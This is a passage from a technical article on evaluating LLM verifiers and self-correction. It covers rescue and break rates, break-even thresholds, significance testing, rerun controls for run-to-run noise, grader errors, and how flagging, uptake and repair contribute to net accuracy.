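The earlier formula leads to the same conclusion with different denominators. Over all 1,319 problems, the rescue rate was 58 of 952, or 6.1%, and the break rate was 50 of 367, or 13.6%. At those rates, the checker breaks even when the model fails on 69.1% of problems, and the model failed on 72.2%. The two tests must agree because both depend on whether rescues outnumber breaks.

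A perfect detector with the same budget of 540 retries would have gained about 66 answers, or 5 points. Doubling the repair rate with the existing detector would have gained about as many. A repair rate of 50% would have gained 187. Hegde treats these as rough estimates because they hold the other rates fixed, and a better detector would flag different kinds of mistakes. About two-thirds of the wrong solutions contained no false equation. For example, the model had misread the question or carried out the wrong plan correctly.

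At most 16% of the wrong solutions had a correct beginning that a repair could keep, so most retries amounted to starting again on a problem the model had just failed. This may explain the low repair rate. The results for flagged right answers also fit this explanation. The second attempt got 25% of them right, close to the model's overall rate of 28%, which suggests that the first answer had little effect on the second.

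LLaMA-2-7B is weak by current standards, and a stronger solver would probably repair more and damage less. The same threshold applies to a stronger solver, with its own values of *R* and *D*. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) describes a consistency check on claims about formation energy whose flags were right only 28% of the time. Acting on those flags would raise accuracy only if the repair rate were more than 2.6 times the damage rate.

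### Rates from repeated samples

The counts so far mostly come from one answer per question. A model that samples its answers may get the same question right on one attempt and wrong on the next, so the question belongs partly in each row of the table. In *Confidence v.s. Critique*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) allowed for this when they measured how models correct themselves.

For tasks with free-form answers, they asked each question ten times, or three times for commercial models, and had the model review every answer. If six of ten first answers were right, those six count towards the break rate and the other four towards the rescue rate. For multiple-choice questions, they used the probabilities that open-weight models assign to each option. They report a Confidence Level, the share of right first answers that stay right (1 − *b*), and a Critique Score, the share of wrong first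 answers that become right (*r*). This Confidence Level is unrelated to the confidence level of a statistical test.

Four of their GSM8K results show how little the rescue rate means by itself. The fifth column applies the break-even formula to their figures.

| Model | Baseline accuracy | Rescue rate | Break rate | Rescue rate needed | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 71.0% | 44.9% | 8.3% | 20.3% | +7.1 points |
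| Llama3-70B | 90.7% | 48.1% | 2.7% | 26.3% | +2.0 points |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 93.6% | 23.9% | 3.2% | 46.8% | −1.5 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95.7% | 7.5% | 0.1% | about 2% | +0.2 points |

GPT-4 Turbo rescued wrong answers at three times the rate of Qwen2.5-72B but lost accuracy, because it also broke 3.2% of a very large number of right answers. Qwen2.5-72B rescued very few wrong answers but gained slightly in accuracy, because it almost never changed a right one.

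Yang and colleagues then tried to improve both rates by changing the instructions. They gave Llama3-8B three review prompts and averaged the results over GSM8K, BoolQ and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions:

| Review prompt | Rescue rate | Break rate |
|---|---|---|
| Asks the question again | 29.3% | 9.1% |
| Suggests that the answer is probably right | 14.6% | 3.8% |
| Asks whether the model is sure | 48.7% | 32.2% |

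The sceptical prompt rescued the most answers and also broke the most. According to the net-effect formula, applied to each task separately, it would have lowered accuracy by 1.9 points on GSM8K, 4.4 on MMLU and 4.8 on BoolQ. The reassuring prompt rescued about half as many answers as the sceptical one and broke fewer than half as many. Adding worked examples of keeping a right answer also lowered both the rescue and break rates, while examples of correcting a wrong one raised both.

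Fine-tuning eased this trade-off. Yang and colleagues trained a Llama 2 model on a mixture of examples that kept a right first answer and examples that corrected a wrong one. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the mixture cut the break rate on BoolQ from 24.2% to 16.3% and raised the rescue rate from 42.8% to 57.8%. Both rates also improved on GSM8K, but on MMLU the rescue rate fell from 28.6% to 24.0%. Both kinds of example were needed, because a model trained only on corrections rescued 98.9% of its wrong BoolQ answers but broke 98.7% of its right ones, which means it had learned to switch between "yes" and "no" almost every time.

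### Unequal stakes and the price of a check

All these thresholds count a broken answer as exactly as bad as a rescued answer is good, and they treat the check as free. Dropping both assumptions takes two more terms. Zhang gives a general formula for pipelines that revise only some answers. When the checker runs on every question, it becomes:

value per question = (1 − *p*)*r* − *w* × *pb* − *k*

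Here *w* is the number of rescues needed to make up for one broken answer, and *k* is the number needed to make up for running one check. The rescue rate needed to break even rises to (*w* × *pb* + *k*) / (1 − *p*). Zhang's experiments cover only the simplest case, with *w* = 1 and *k* = 0, but readers can use the published counts to work out other cases.

Olmo-3.1-32B, an open model, reviewed its own answers to the 3,270 BoolQ questions. It rescued 96 wrong answers and broke 40 correct ones, so accuracy rose by 1.7 percentage points. Suppose a rescued answer is worth $1 and each check costs one cent, or $32.70 for the whole set.

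| Cost of a broken answer | Value of the review before its price | Value after its price |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | +$56 | +$23.30 |
| $2 | +$16 | −$16.70 |
| $3 | −$24 | −$56.70 |

The accuracy gain is the same in every row. If checks were free, the review would lose money only once a broken answer cost more than $2.40, since 96 / 40 = 2.4. At one cent per check, it already loses money when a broken answer costs $2.

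It isn't obvious that *w* should be anything other than 1. A wrong answer is just as bad for the person who receives it whether the checker or the solver introduced the error. A higher weight makes sense if the questions the checker breaks matter more than those it rescues, or if people rely more on an answer because they know it was checked. It also makes sense when a checker is added to a system already in use, because people may have built their work around the cases that used to succeed. If the stakes vary a lot between questions, a developer should weight each case separately instead of using a single *w*.

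In practice, checking can take a lot of extra computation. In Tanveer's experiment, using gpt-oss-20b as the reviewer took about 23,700 extra tokens for each additional right answer. An external verifier also adds delay and memory use. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026) recommends counting both and reporting them alongside fixes and harmful changes.

Running the stronger check on only some of the questions saves resources. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026), a weaker verifier scores each answer first, and the system accepts it, rejects it or sends it to a stronger check. The best policy minimises the share of cases sent to the stronger check plus two separately weighted penalties, one for accepting wrong answers and one for rejecting right ones. These penalties apply to verdicts, so they don't correspond exactly to rescues and breaks. For example, accepting a wrong answer incurs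 a penalty, although in the table of four outcomes the case just stays unsolved.

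## How much of the table is chance

Developers estimate a checker's rescue and break rates from a limited number of questions, although the break-even thresholds treat both rates as known. In Tanveer's olympiad experiment, two of the reviewers each changed the outcome on 12 of the 100 problems. With gpt-oss-20b as the reviewer, all 12 changes were rescues, so accuracy rose by 12 points. When the solver reviewed its own work, nine were rescues and three were breaks, so accuracy rose by 6 points. Only the 12-point gain is too large to attribute to chance.

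### Testing the changed outcomes

The usual test for such counts is McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947. It uses only the questions whose outcome changed, since the others don't affect the net effect. If a checker does as much harm as good, each changed outcome is equally likely to be a rescue or a break, so the changes should split like tosses of a fair coin. The exact version of the test calculates how often a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as the one observed.

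Twelve coin tosses can come out in 4,096 ways. Two of these are all heads or all tails, so the *p*-value for 12 rescues and no breaks is 2 / 4,096, or 0.0005. For nine rescues and three breaks, 598 sequences have at least nine heads or at least nine tails, so the *p*-value is 598 / 4,096, or 0.146. A fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about one time in seven. By convention, a result is statistically significant if its *p*-value is below 0.05.

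The same calculation works for counts from earlier sections:

| Comparison | Rescued | Broken | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b as reviewer, olympiad problems | 12 | 0 | 0.0005 |
| Solver reviewing itself, olympiad problems | 9 | 3 | 0.146 |
| Critic with Qwen-3-8B, HotpotQA, one pair of runs | 7 | 11 | 0.48 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus revising its answers, GSM8K | 27 | 31 | 0.69 |
| Llama-3.1-70B reviewing itself, BoolQ | 122 | 159 | 0.03 |

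Phi-4-reasoning-plus changed 58 outcomes but still has the highest *p*-value, because its rescues and breaks nearly balanced. A high *p*-value therefore doesn't mean that a checker left outcomes unchanged. Llama-3.1-70B lost only 1.1 points of accuracy, but with 281 changed outcomes that loss is hard to explain by chance.

Very small counts can't reach significance. Five rescues and no breaks give *p* = 0.0625, and six give 0.031. In *Consistency Is Not Correction*, Sethi (2026) turns this into a check that developers can make before an experiment. A checker that never breaks a right answer can change outcomes only where the solver was wrong, so it can't produce more changes than there were baseline errors. In one of Sethi's own tests the solver had made four errors, so even a perfect checker couldn't have produced a significant result.

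The exact test is slightly too strict. A common alternative, the mid-*p* version, counts only half the probability of the observed split. It gives 0.092 for nine against three, and five rescues out of five become significant at 0.031. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared the two versions on simulated data with 500 questions. Both kept false alarms near 5%, but the exact test typically detected a real difference 76% of the time and the mid-*p* test 79%.

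### The size of the effect, and how many questions it takes

A *p*-value doesn't show how large the net effect might be. For that, score each question +1 if the checker rescued it, −1 if it broke it and 0 otherwise. The net effect is the average of these scores. With *c* for the share of outcomes that changed, *d* for the net effect and *N* for the number of questions:

standard error = √((*c* − *d*²) / *N*)

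An approximate 95% interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the net effect to 1.96 above it. For gpt-oss-20b that is 5.6 to 18.4 points, and for self-review −0.7 to 12.7 points. The intervals overlap substantially, and Tanveer's direct comparison of the two reviewers found no significant difference (*p* = 0.238). So the experiment shows that gpt-oss-20b helped, but doesn't establish whether it helped more than self-review.

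Pairing the results by problem makes these intervals much narrower. If the 52% and 64% had come from two different sets of 100 problems, the interval for the 12-point gain would run from −1.6 to 25.6 points.

The same formula can be solved for the number of questions an experiment needs. Kotawala uses the standard target of an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 0.05 level, which requires about 7.85 × (*c* − *d*²) / *d*² questions.

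| True net effect | Questions needed if 12% of outcomes change | Questions needed if 3% change |
|---|---|---|
| 6 points | 250 | (impossible) |
| 2 points | 2,350 | 580 |
| 1 point | 9,400 | 2,350 |

A checker that changes few outcomes needs a smaller test, because fewer rescues and breaks cancel each other out. But many checkers of strong solvers add only one or two percentage points, and a test of 200 questions will usually miss an effect that small.

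Public leaderboards have the same problem. Kotawala examined 40 pairs of models on the first Open LLM Leaderboard and found that 11 of the gaps were too small for the number of questions. Every gap above five points was large enough, but no gap of two points or less was. Among the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 questions, four of the nine gaps between neighbours were too small. Correcting for how the questions are grouped into 14 subjects raised that count to six, because questions on the same subject tend to favour the same model and so provide less information than independent questions.

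Several popular sample-size calculators assume two separate samples, and a tempting adjustment for paired data then gives about half the number of questions needed. In Kotawala's example, with accuracies of 65% and 60%, the adjustment gave 515 questions instead of 1,028.

### When the checker breaks nothing

The gpt-oss-20b reviewer broke none of the 52 answers that were right at the start, but 52 answers are too few to show that it is safe.

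If the true break rate is *b*, the chance of seeing no breaks in 52 right answers is (1 − *b*)⁵². This chance falls to 5% when *b* is 5.6%, so break rates up to 5.6% are compatible with the result at the usual one-sided 95% level. Dividing three by the number of right answers gives a quick approximation of this limit, here 5.8%.

The reviewer rescued 25% of the wrong answers. If its true break rate were 5.6% and both rates held for other solvers, it would lower the accuracy of any solver that already gets more than about 82% right. Breaking none of the 52 right answers is therefore enough to recommend this reviewer for the solver in the experiment, which got 52% right, but not for a much stronger one.

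Showing that the break rate is below 1% takes 299 answers that were right at baseline, with no breaks among them. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995. A test on hard questions has few such answers, so it provides little evidence about breaks. A pilot with five baseline successes and no breaks is compatible with a break rate of 45%.

### Rescues and breaks without a checker

So far, chance has meant which questions happened to be in the test. A language model's answers also vary from run to run, so some can appear rescued or broken even without a verifier.

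If a solver gets a task right with probability *q* and the two runs are independent, the first run fails and the second succeeds, which looks like a rescue, with probability (1 − *q*) × *q*. The opposite order looks like a break and is equally likely. This probability is zero for tasks the solver always or never gets right, and it peaks at 25% for tasks it solves half the time. A model that guesses among four options would show a rescue on about 19% of questions.

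Take a set of tasks of which the solver always solves 40%, solves 30% half the time, and never solves the remaining 30%. Running the baseline pipeline twice gives:

- 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 7.5% of tasks rescued
- 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 7.5% of tasks broken

The net effect is zero, as expected, and McNemar's test would usually show no significant difference. But the rescue and break rates are misleading. Baseline accuracy is 55%, so the rerun has a rescue rate of 7.5 / 45, or 16.7%, and a break rate of 7.5 / 55, or 13.6%. A developer who added a useless checker to the second run could therefore report that it fixes one in six wrong answers.

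Real agents can vary even more than this. *ORAgentBench* (2026) ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro three times on 107 planning and optimisation tasks. The model solved 14 tasks every time, 60 never and 33 only sometimes. If we pick two of the three runs at random and label one "baseline" and the other "checked", each of those 33 tasks has a one-in-three chance of looking rescued and the same chance of looking broken, which gives 11 rescues and 11 breaks on average. The model solved about 29 tasks per run, so the apparent break rate would be 38% even though no verifier was used.

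Scores vary between runs even at temperature zero, which turns off random sampling. Bjarnason and colleagues ran six coding agents ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, and single-run scores at temperature zero had a standard deviation above 1.5 points. If results on the 500 tasks vary independently, a standard deviation of 1.5 points corresponds to about 11% of tasks rescued and 11% broken between any two runs.

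### Two kinds of noise

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two sources of luck. Prediction noise comes from the different answers a model gives to the same question. Data noise comes from the choice of questions, since another equally good set might have been easier or harder. Their variances add up to the total:

total variance = variance of *q* across questions + average of *q*(1 − *q*)

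The average of *q*(1 − *q*) is both the prediction variance and the share of tasks that a rerun appears to rescue. In the example with 40%, 30% and 30% of tasks, the total variance is 0.2475, with 0.0750 from prediction noise and 0.1725 from data noise.

When two pipelines answer the same questions, much of the data noise cancels because a hard question is hard for both. Prediction noise doesn't cancel, because each pipeline has its own. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that prediction noise was usually the larger part of what remained. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports a similar result for agents on four research tasks. Repeated runs of the same configuration accounted for 53.9% of the variance in scores, and differences between configurations accounted for the other 46.1%.

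Averaging repeated runs reduces prediction noise, so a small benchmark can detect smaller differences between models. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a model with 50% accuracy has to differ from another by about 11 points to reach significance if the analysis ignores pairing. Wang puts the figure at 8 points with pairing, and 2 to 4 points with pairing and averaging. But averaging can't reduce data noise, because repeated runs don't add new tasks.

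On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, lowering the temperature from 0.8 to 0.2 left the total noise about the same. Prediction noise was the larger part at 0.8, and data noise was the larger part at 0.2.

Wang also gives a rule of thumb that two runs with accuracy *p* differ on about *p*(1 − *p*) of the questions, half in each direction. For the *ORAgentBench* runs, the rule predicts 20%, and the actual figure is 21%. The rule is good enough for planning, but a developer who wants to correct a table should measure the variation.

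### The rerun control

The simplest way to measure it is to run the baseline pipeline a second time:

1. Run the baseline pipeline on every task and score it.
2. Run it again, independently, with the same settings.
3. Run the checked pipeline.
4. Compare the checked run with the first baseline run, and count rescues and breaks.
5. Compare the second baseline run with the first in the same way, and subtract these counts.

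We can see what the subtraction gives by adding an imaginary checker to the earlier invented set of tasks. It raises the success rate from 50% to 80% on the hit-or-miss tasks and from 0% to 10% on the tasks the solver never got right. It lowers the success rate from 100% to 98% on the tasks the solver always got right.

| | Rescued | Broken | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked run against first baseline run | 15.0% | 3.8% | +11.2 points |
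| Second baseline run against first | 7.5% | 7.5% | 0 |
| Difference | +7.5 | −3.7 | +11.2 points |

Half of the apparent rescues would have happened on a rerun without the checker. There were fewer breaks than a rerun alone would produce, because the checker made the solver more reliable on tasks it only sometimes got right. The checker still broke some runs of tasks that the solver always got right without it. The negative number in that column doesn't show this harm, because larger gains on other tasks offset it.

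If the checker changes a task's success probability from *q* to *s*, the extra rescues average (1 − *q*)(*s* − *q*) and the extra breaks average *q*(*q* − *s*). Their difference is *s* − *q*, the true change in the success rate. The control therefore corrects the split between rescues and breaks without changing the expected net effect.

Several reruns are better than one, because on 100 tasks like these the number of chance rescues in a single rerun would typically vary between about 5 and 10. With *K* baseline runs, a task that succeeded *k* times adds *k*(*K* − *k*) / (*K*(*K* − 1)) to both the expected number of chance rescues and the expected number of chance breaks.

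When the answers before and after checking share a draft, a checker that does nothing leaves the rescued and broken cells empty, so this control isn't needed to account for differences between drafts. But the review and revision are still random. Tanveer used a temperature of 0.7 for every call, so another run on the same 100 drafts would probably have changed a somewhat different set of answers. New drafts would also have given different counts. To measure this variation, the developer has to repeat the review, and ideally the drafts too.

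An experiment can also appear to use a shared draft when it doesn't. Sethi tested three controllers that replace an answer when a verifier finds too little agreement. On 60 GSM8K problems, none of them replaced any answers. The outcome still changed on one problem because each controller had requested its own first answer from the model, and identical requests at temperature zero gave different answers on that problem. Sethi noticed this because the experiment logged every replacement, and recommends always reporting how often a checker acted.

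### Counting only tasks that always fail or always succeed

Another way to keep chance out of the table is to use only tasks on which the solver is consistent. *Opera* (Mei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does this for a critic that monitors coding agents as they work.

The critic reviews the agent's progress every few turns, and also when the agent repeats itself, runs into errors or reports that it has finished. If it finds a problem, it drafts a note with the evidence, a suggested correction and a criterion for when the problem is solved. The critic model then accepts or rejects the note in a separate call. An accepted note stays in the agent's context until the critic model confirms, in another separate call, that the agent has met the criterion. Only one note can be open at a time.

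With Qwen3.8-27B as the agent and GPT-5.6 Sol as the critic, the success rates were as follows, each with its standard deviation over three runs:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Without critic | With Opera | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 65.9% ± 1.7 | 73.8% ± 2.3 | 7.9 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (subset) | 100 | 75.3% ± 1.2 | 79.3% ± 3.5 | 4.0 points |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 113 | 32.4% ± 1.0 | 41.3% ± 3.1 | 8.9 points |

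The gains on Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE are more than four times their standard errors. The gain on SWE-Bench Pro is less than twice its standard error, which is weak evidence with only three runs on each side. These standard errors include prediction noise but not data noise. Without the step that accepts or rejects notes, the three gains shrank to 2.6, 3.0 and 4.5 points, so that step seems to matter.

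To find out where the gains came from, Mei and colleagues counted rescues only among tasks the agent never solved without the critic, and breaks (which they call regressions) only among tasks it always solved without the critic. Stronger agents had higher rates of both. Mei and colleagues suggest that stronger agents act on feedback more readily, whether or not it is right.

Counting only tasks that the agent never solved without the critic removes many chance flips, but "never" appears to mean in three runs, since the paper's case studies describe successes as "0/3 without the critic". A task that the agent solves 30% of the time fails three runs in a row with probability 0.7³, or 34%. The agent then has a 30% chance of solving it on the next run, even if the critic has no effect. It would take nine runs to bring the 34% below 5%.

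In the invented set of tasks, 33.75% of all tasks fail three times in a row and land in the "never solved" group. One in nine of these is a hit-or-miss task, so a plain rerun would rescue 5.6% of the group, a third of the 16.7% it would rescue after a single baseline run. On real benchmarks, a rerun may rescue a larger share. The distribution behind Wang's rule of thumb implies that an agent with accuracy *p* would solve *p* / 4 of the tasks it had just failed three times, which is 16% for Qwen3.8-27B on Terminal-Bench.

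By the same calculation, chance rescues rise with accuracy, so part of the stronger agents' higher rescue rate may be luck. The rate of chance breaks among tasks solved three times out of three would be (1 − *p*) / 4, which falls with accuracy. Luck alone would therefore give stronger agents fewer breaks, but Mei and colleagues found more, so that part of their finding is harder to attribute to luck.

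This kind of luck is an example of regression to the mean: cases selected for an extreme result tend to be less extreme the next time. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) found it in reruns of benchmark tasks with saved results, where recorded successes tended to score lower and recorded failures higher. In one set of 87 tasks, an agent passed 24 at least once in five runs but only 12 in all five.

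The remedy is to use one set of baseline runs to choose the tasks and another to measure the chance rescues. If the agent solves 6% of its "never solved" tasks in fresh runs without the critic and 25% with it, the critic accounts for about 19 percentage points. Mei and colleagues make a related comparison between the critic's success rate and the rate expected without it on the same tasks, which doesn't depend on selecting the failures.

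### Errors in the grading

A right answer can also move between cells because the success rule marks it wrong. This happens most easily when a checker rewords a correct answer.

*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) tested four automatic graders for mathematics by rewriting reference answers in ways that don't change their meaning. The graders accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Spaces and punctuation caused most of the rejections by the two strictest graders, so an answer could pass on its own and fail with a full stop after it. These two graders were settings of the same software library, and they disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites. Models produce such rewrites less often than Xin did, so the figures don't give the error rate on a real benchmark.

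*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of grading errors. When rule-based graders err, they mostly reject right answers. Unit tests and language models used as judges more often err by accepting wrong ones. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, one rule-based grader rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

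Suppose that both pipelines answer the same 80% of questions correctly but word their answers differently, and that a grader rejects 10.4% of right answers at random. It will accept the first wording and reject the second on 0.8 × 0.896 × 0.104, or 7.5%, of all questions. These look like broken answers, and another 7.5% look like rescues. The language-model judge would create more false flips, on about 15% of questions in each direction. Real grading errors often depend on the question, so the grader misjudges both wordings and creates fewer false flips.

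Random grading errors add equally to the rescued and broken cells, so the net effect stays roughly unbiased, and a rerun control captures both these errors and the solver's own variation. Systematic errors are more dangerous. If the grader rejects 2% of right answers in the baseline's format and 10% in the checked pipeline's format, then 7.8% of questions look broken and only 1.4% look rescued. The checked pipeline appears to lose 6.4 points although it changed no answers. The loss would be significant under McNemar's test, and the rerun control would not reveal the problem because both baseline runs use the same format.

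A grader can also miss a rescue. One grader that Xin tested accepts any number within 0.01% of the reference, so it marks 10,001 as right when the answer is 10,000. If the checker corrects 10,001 to 10,000, the table records the answer as right both with and without the checker.

The rescued and broken cells usually contain few enough cases for a person to read them all. In Tanveer's experiment, reading 12 cases per reviewer would have been enough. A sample of the unchanged cases is also worth reading, because a hidden rescue can only be found there.

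### What separate runs can't show

Even with perfect grading and unlimited runs, it may be impossible to tell from the counts how many individual runs a checker helped or harmed. If a task succeeds half the time both with and without the checker, the checker may do nothing, or it may rescue every run that would have failed and break every run that would have succeeded.

Statisticians know this problem from medicine and from tests of websites, where nobody can observe the same person both with and without a treatment. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, proves that even a randomised experiment generally can't determine the fraction of people harmed. It can only set limits. If a task succeeds with probability *q* without the checker and *s* with it, the tightest possible limits are:

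max(0, *q* − *s*) ≤ share of runs harmed ≤ min(*q*, 1 − *s*)

These are the earlier bounds for papers that give only totals, applied to each task separately. For the imaginary checker in the rerun example, overall accuracy rose from 55% to 66.2%. Based on those two figures alone, the share of runs harmed could be anywhere from 0% to 33.8%. Knowing the success probabilities for each group of tasks narrows the range to between 0.8% and 6.8%. The 3.8% in the broken cell lies inside that range, but it is what two independent runs would show, not an estimate of the harm.

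The limits are equal when one of the two outcomes is certain. If the solver always succeeds on a task without the checker, every failure with the checker is harm, and if it always fails without the checker, every success with the checker is a rescue. Mei and colleagues' choice of tasks is therefore sound in theory. Its only weakness is that three runs can't establish that the solver always succeeds or always fails.

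A shared draft also avoids the problem, because the developer sees the outcomes with and without the verifier for the same draft. If the draft was right and the final answer is wrong, this review and revision broke it. But the same reviewer might have left the draft unchanged on another run.

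## Tracing outcomes through flagging, revision and repair

When both pipelines share a draft, a developer can follow each answer from the draft to the final output. This helps explain why a checker improved or worsened the results, which the four counts alone can't do. A wrong answer may stay wrong because the checker missed the error, the solver kept its answer despite the criticism, or the new answer was also wrong.

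### The steps behind a rescue and a break

Suppose the solver revises an answer only after a flag. To rescue a wrong draft, the checker has to flag it, the solver has to change it, and the new answer has to be right:

rescue rate = detection rate × uptake × repair rate

The detection rate is the share of wrong drafts that the checker flags. Uptake is the share of those drafts that the solver then changes. The repair rate is the share of changed drafts that become right. Changed drafts that stay wrong are miscorrections.

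A right draft breaks in much the same way:

break rate = false-flag rate × uptake on false flags × damage rate

The damage rate is the share of changed correct drafts that become wrong. Uptake appears in both formulas, but its value can differ between them because a solver may follow good criticism more often than bad. Both products are exact for any set of logged cases, because each rate is calculated only from the cases that got through the previous step. In Hegde's break-even rule, *R* and *D* each combine the last two steps.

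The type of question determines some of these rates in advance. If a problem has a single right answer, any change to a right answer makes it wrong, so the damage rate is 100%. On a yes-or-no question, any change to a wrong answer makes it right, so the repair rate is 100% too. With code, several outputs can pass the tests, so a developer has to measure both rates.

### Three reviewers and the same 100 drafts

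Tanveer recorded every step for three reviewers of the same olympiad solutions, which Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had written. In self-review, that model was also the reviewer. Each percentage below is a share of the count in the row above it, except in the two rows of final rates.

| | Self-review | gpt-oss-20b | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| Flagged | 41 (85.4%) | 27 (56.3%) | 2 (4.2%) |
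| Changed | 32 (78.0%) | 24 (88.9%) | 0 |
| Became right | 9 (28.1%) | 12 (50.0%) | – |
| **Rescue rate** | **18.8%** | **25.0%** | **0%** |
| Right drafts | 52 | 52 | 52 |
| Flagged | 18 (34.6%) | 1 (1.9%) | 0 |
| Changed | 3 (16.7%) | 0 | – |
| Became wrong | 3 (100%) | – | – |
| **Break rate** | **5.8%** | **0%** | **0%** |

Self-review found 14 more errors than gpt-oss-20b but led to three fewer rescues, because most of the changed answers were still wrong. The two reviewers therefore need different improvements. The next table shows how many rescues each would produce if one step worked perfectly and the other rates stayed the same.

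| | Actual rescues | Perfect detection | Perfect uptake | Perfect repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | 9 | 10.5 | 11.5 | 32 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 12 | 21.3 | 13.5 | 24 |

Better detection would hardly help self-review, but it could nearly double the rescues from gpt-oss-20b's reviews. These estimates are rough because the errors a reviewer misses may also be harder to repair. The two reviewers' repair rates aren't strictly comparable either, because each reviewer sent a different set of wrong drafts back to the solver, and the two sets may not be equally hard to repair.

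Tanveer's title, *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, is stronger than the evidence. The difference in false flags is clear, since self-review falsely flagged 17 right drafts that gpt-oss-20b accepted, while gpt-oss-20b falsely flagged none that self-review accepted. But gpt-oss-20b led self-review by six points, and three of those came from extra rescues, even though it found fewer errors. Tanveer found no significant difference in repair (*p* = 0.096) and treats that result as an absence of evidence. Tanveer also describes detection and benefit as inversely ordered, but Llama-3.1-8B came last on both.

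In an earlier study, *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) found that self-correction is weakest at detecting mistakes. They told Google's PaLM 2 where the first mistake in its reasoning was and had it regenerate that step and continue from there. Across five tasks, this rescued between 18% and 44% of the wrong answers, compared with between 5% and 22% when they chose the step at random. When models had to find the first mistake themselves, the best, GPT-4, found it only 53% of the time.

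Self-review in Tanveer's experiment seems to show the opposite, with high detection and poor repair. The two results may be compatible, because PaLM 2 received the exact location of a real mistake, whereas Tanveer counts a flag as right whenever the draft's final answer is wrong, even if the critique blames the wrong step. Some of the 23 miscorrections may therefore have followed critiques that misidentified the error. Checking this would require reading the critiques and judging whether each identified a real error.

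### False flags that do no harm

In self-review, the reviewer rejected 18 correct drafts, more than a third of the total. The break rate was still fairly low, at 5.8%, because the solver returned the same answer in 15 of those 18 cases.

In one of the other three, the task was to count circles, and the solver had correctly answered 17. The reviewer objected that some of the circles would coincide, citing the nine-point circle, a standard result in geometry. The solver accepted this and changed its answer to 7.

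If the solver had changed its answer after all 18 false flags, all 18 right answers would have become wrong, since each problem has only one correct answer. With the nine actual rescues, accuracy would have been 43%, compared with 52% without a reviewer. A solver that revised after every false flag would probably also have changed the nine flagged wrong answers that the actual solver kept. At the observed repair rate, those changes would have added two or three rescues and brought accuracy to about 46%, still below the baseline.

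A low break rate can therefore come from a solver that ignores bad criticism. The same reviewer might cause another solver to break many more right answers, since models differ in how they respond to a challenge. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 abandoned 4 of 20 sampled right answers when asked whether it was sure, while some other models abandoned none.

The solver may not have ignored the criticism when it left an answer unchanged. It changed 78% of its flagged wrong answers but only 17% of its flagged right ones, so it had some ability to tell the two apart. It may have considered the criticism and rejected it, or solved the problem again and reached the same number. The answer looks the same in all these cases, so a developer has to read the revision to find the reason.

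When a solver gives up a right answer, it often adopts another model's answer. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) examined 51 cases in which a model had the right answer, saw another model's wrong answer and switched to a wrong answer. In 49 of them, it switched to the answer it had seen. Labelling the message as coming from a teammate or a tool made no detectable difference. A critique that points to a suspicious step without proposing an answer might be safer, but the experiment did not test this.

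Tanveer's figures cover one solver, one round of revision and 100 problems with numerical answers. Some of the most interesting rates are based on very few cases, such as the three broken answers. With the shortened input, the reviewers saw only the last 2,000 characters of each solution, so they could not check the earlier steps of long ones. With the original, longer input, Llama-3.1-8B had mostly returned empty text, so its lack of effect may depend on the prompt.

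If all 16 of gpt-oss-20b's unreadable reviews were of wrong drafts, the model flagged 27 of the 32 wrong drafts (84%) for which it produced a readable verdict. This is almost the same rate as self-review. The unreadable reviews may therefore partly explain the finding that self-review detects more errors.

### How often solvers act on good criticism

In *Precise but Uncoupled*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured uptake on a much larger scale, with 4,181 competition problems. They compared two ways of organising agents that all ran on gpt-oss-120b. In the pipeline design, a planner breaks the problem down, an executor writes an answer, and a reviewer approves it or returns it with criticism. In the discussion design, three agents work on one shared answer and submit it only when all three approve.

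| | Pipeline | Discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Flags that point to a real error | 86.1% | 64.4% |
| Useful criticism that changes the answer | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Reviewer-guided repair rate | 5.1% | 28.6% |
| False flags that change a right answer | 8% | 29% |
| Problems right on first submission | 72.8% | 78.6% |

The pipeline's reviewer was right more often, but its useful criticism usually left the answer unchanged. In the discussion design, nearly all useful criticism led to a change, but so did far more of the false flags. If the repair rate is a share of useful criticisms, 100 flags led to about four repairs and one broken answer in the pipeline, and to about 18 repairs and 10 broken answers in the discussion, which gives the discussion the larger net gain.

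The two designs differed in the quality of their revisions as well as in uptake, which Yang, Jiang and colleagues emphasise. Among problems with a wrong first answer, the pipeline attempted a revision in 51% of cases and the discussion in 74%. About 21% of the pipeline's attempts succeeded, compared with 35% of the discussion's. Across these problems, better revisions contributed slightly more to the discussion's advantage than more frequent ones. When only useful criticism is considered, uptake contributed more.

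They also tried to raise uptake within the pipeline. When the solver had to acknowledge each criticism in words, uptake fell from 33.6% to 17.5% and final accuracy fell from 85.2% to 82.5%. The solver could follow this instruction without changing its answer. Placing the criticism directly in the solver's working context raised final accuracy to 86.3%, although uptake was only 22.7%, compared with 33.6% in the original pipeline. Higher uptake is therefore not a reliable sign of higher accuracy, even within the same basic design.

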